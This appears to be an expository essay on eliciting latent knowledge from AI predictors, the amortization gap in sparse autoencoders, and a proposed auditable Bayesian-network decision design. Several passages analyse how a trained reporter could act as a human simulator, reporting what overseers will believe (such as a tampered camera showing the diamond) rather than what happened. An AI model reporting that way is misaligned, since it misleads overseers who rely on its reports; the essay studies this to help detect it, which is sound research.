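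Encryption can produce implied beliefs that no one can compute. If a predictor sees an encrypted message and its network includes the encryption method, the message may determine the original text almost completely. The implied probability that the text mentions the diamond is then close to 0% or 100%. But breaking a good cipher would take far too long. The predictor might instead settle on 5%, based on how often such messages mention diamonds, in which case a reporter that answers 5% conceals nothing.

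A predictor can accurately forecast what a camera will show without working out what is happening off camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could hardly foresee what a tampered camera will show unless it represented the tampering. This is convincing if the predictor has already inferred that the diamond was stolen, because without the tampering it would predict an empty pedestal. But a predictor that missed both the theft and the tampering would predict a diamond on the pedestal, which is what the tampered camera shows. Its training loss would be as low as that of a predictor that had inferred both.

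The loss would distinguish the two predictors only if the tampering eventually affected the video. Christiano and colleagues describe a burglar who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that often failed to infer such screens would assign the rips too low a probability, and training would tend to improve its inferences. If the tampering never leaves a visible trace, training on the video can't correct the predictor in this way. The predictor might still infer the tampering from what it learned in other situations, but nobody can rely on that.

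An auditor can look for evidence that the predictor has computed the missing belief. If editing some pattern in its activations changes its predictions the way a burglary should, the predictor probably represents burglaries, and she can check whether that pattern is present in the case at hand. Failing to find such a pattern is much weaker evidence that the belief is absent, because probes can miss beliefs that a network represents in an unexpected form.

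### Training a reporter when people also approximate

People also approximate, and one of the training proposals in *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses this. A trusted operator tampers with the vault and then says what happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. Both use the same Bayesian network, but their computed beliefs differ because they considered different hypotheses. An observer who picks three weaknesses at random has a 3% chance of including the right one.

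A reporter that imitated the observer would get such cases wrong, so the operator's answers seem to favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that training could instead produce a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human network and checks all 100 weaknesses. It would make a mistake only when the predictor had also missed the tampering, and the direct translator would then make the same mistake. But this reporter would still fail on an attack that depends on physics missing from the human network, because inference in a model can't supply a hypothesis that the model doesn't contain.

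Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters for computing time. A human simulator has to do inference in a person's entire network, whereas a translator can reuse the inference the predictor has done. The translator's advantage disappears if the training cases require only easy inference, or if the predictor is so large that translation takes a long time. Harder training cases don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could handle an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this proposal than about the ones before it, and leave open whether someone could design suitable cases.

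Another approach penalizes a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it depends on. The predictor presumably works out where the diamond is before it finishes predicting the video, so the penalty should favour reporters that use the earlier result. But a reporter could depend on even less of the computation by stopping as soon as there is evidence either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is.

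Suppose a burglar first rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether he steals the diamond. The reporter would then stop early and answer that the diamond is safe. An incomplete calculation can therefore make a report wrong even when the predictor would have computed the right answer a few steps later.

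### Interpretability tools infer approximately too

A researcher could try to read the network's beliefs from its activations instead of training a reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider the two approaches closely related. Reading the activations is easy if a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room. It is harder if the concept corresponds to a complicated function of many activations, and a sufficiently flexible tool could then produce the structure the researcher hopes to find even if the network doesn't contain it.

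A widely used tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, tries to keep the interpretation simple. It assumes that each vector of activations is approximately the sum of a few directions from a long list, with positive strengths:

activations ≈ z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + …

Researchers inspect the inputs on which a direction is strong and give it a name. To use the names, they need to find the strengths for each new vector, which is an inference problem. The careful method searches for strengths that reproduce the vector with the smallest total, much like the method that recovered the million-number list in Steinhardt's example. A standard sparse autoencoder avoids the search by using an *encoder*, which computes each strength in one step:

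zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · activations + bᵢ)

The encoder is a case of amortized inference, so it can have an amortization gap. A small example shows that more training can't always close this gap. Suppose the list contains the directions A ("camera"), B ("damage") and C ("burglary"), all of length 1. A and B are 120 degrees apart, and C equals A + B. If the network represents a burglary with a strength of 1, the careful method finds C alone, with a total strength of 1, rather than A and B together, with a total of 2.

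The encoder should also report C here, and should leave it at zero when only A or only B is present, however strong they are. To leave it at zero in those cases, it needs weights for C with w · A ≤ 0, w · B ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0. But then

w · C + b = w · A + w · B + b ≤ 0

so the encoder leaves C at zero during a burglary too. Depending on its other weights, it may report a camera and damage, or nothing at all. If researchers adjust the encoder so that it does detect C, it will sometimes report burglaries when only a strong A or a strong B is present.

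The same proof applies to any direction that is a positive combination of others on the list. Real encoders may tolerate small errors, and activations don't become arbitrarily large, so how much this matters in a particular network has to be measured. A researcher can keep the list of directions fixed, run the careful search on a sample of activation vectors, and compare the strengths it finds with the encoder's. Cremer and colleagues used the same approach to measure the gap in variational autoencoders.

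The careful search finds the best strengths only for the given list of directions. Training usually adjusts the list and the encoder together, so the directions may have changed to suit the encoder's limitations, just as learned scores can change to suit belief propagation. So even a perfect search wouldn't show that the network itself uses these directions. The researcher would have to test that by editing them.

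### Moving the decision into a readable network

An institution could avoid much of this difficulty by not letting a language model make the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes such a design, the *Glassbox Framework*. It revives the hope Bostrom and Yudkowsky expressed for the bank's mortgage decisions.

Experts build a Bayesian network that represents the rules for a decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A language model reads the applicant's documents and proposes values for the network's variables. The network computes the probabilities, and a language model puts the result into words. A rejected applicant could challenge a particular node, probability table or piece of evidence instead of arguing with an explanation constructed afterwards.

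The network also checks whether the proposed values fit together. In Leonelli's example, the language model is confident that an applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the language model looks at the income evidence again. After the second reading, the trace gives these probabilities:

| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 91% |
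| Resident | 97% |
| Sufficient contributions | 88% |
| No income received | 83% |
| Eligible | 87% |

The applicant is hypothetical and nobody has built the system, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show the format and how an auditor could use such a trace. If the law requires all four conditions, eligibility can't be more probable than the least probable condition, which has a probability of 83%. If the conditions were independent, the probability of eligibility would be only about 64%. So either the network allows some people to qualify without meeting every condition, or the figures are incoherent. An auditor can ask which is true, but she would have nothing to check if she saw only the decision.

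The hardest part is translating language into variables. Leonelli argues that the language model's reading should enter the network as *virtual evidence*, a likelihood ratio that shifts a variable's probability, because fixing the variable with certainty would make the network inherit all the model's mistakes. In the medical case, suppose a doctor's handwritten note seems to say that the test was positive, and the note is four times as likely to look this way if the test was positive as if it was negative. The probability of illness then rises from 1% to 3.1%. It would rise to 15.4% if the system treated the positive result as certain.

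The ratio of four would come from a language model, whose probabilities describe the next piece of text. Leonelli says that no existing method turns these probabilities into suitable likelihood ratios in a principled way. The proposal makes the calculation that uses the ratio readable, but the ratio itself depends on a system that is as hard to inspect as before. Leonelli also warns that a language pipeline could systematically miss the passages that matter, so that even a correct network produces wrong answers.

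Repeated questioning can itself introduce errors, because the language model rereads the documents until its answers are coherent or the conflict proves impossible to resolve. Some applicants have unusual combinations of circumstances, and their files will keep triggering the check. If each rereading has an independent 20% chance of wrongly removing the conflict, there is a 67% chance that this happens within five attempts. The final trace would then look consistent, so an auditor would need to see the discarded answers as well as the accepted ones.

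Leonelli also claims that the structure people inspect is the one that produces the output. This is true if inference is exact. With an approximate algorithm, the output also depends on settings that don't appear in the diagram. The paper lists five open problems, including the translation from language and the governance of the network, but not the amount of computation that inference requires.

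This omission is harmless in the benefit example, since exact inference on five variables takes almost no time. Exact inference may also be feasible on larger networks of rules if their treewidth is low. An institution could make low treewidth a condition of approval by requiring designers to demonstrate an elimination order whose largest table fits on an ordinary computer. This would restrict which rules the network can represent, and designers might have to leave out real connections between variables.

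A network that meets the condition can still contain the wrong rules. Leonelli points out that its traces would then be coherent but wrong, and that people might trust them more than a language model's answer because they look orderly.
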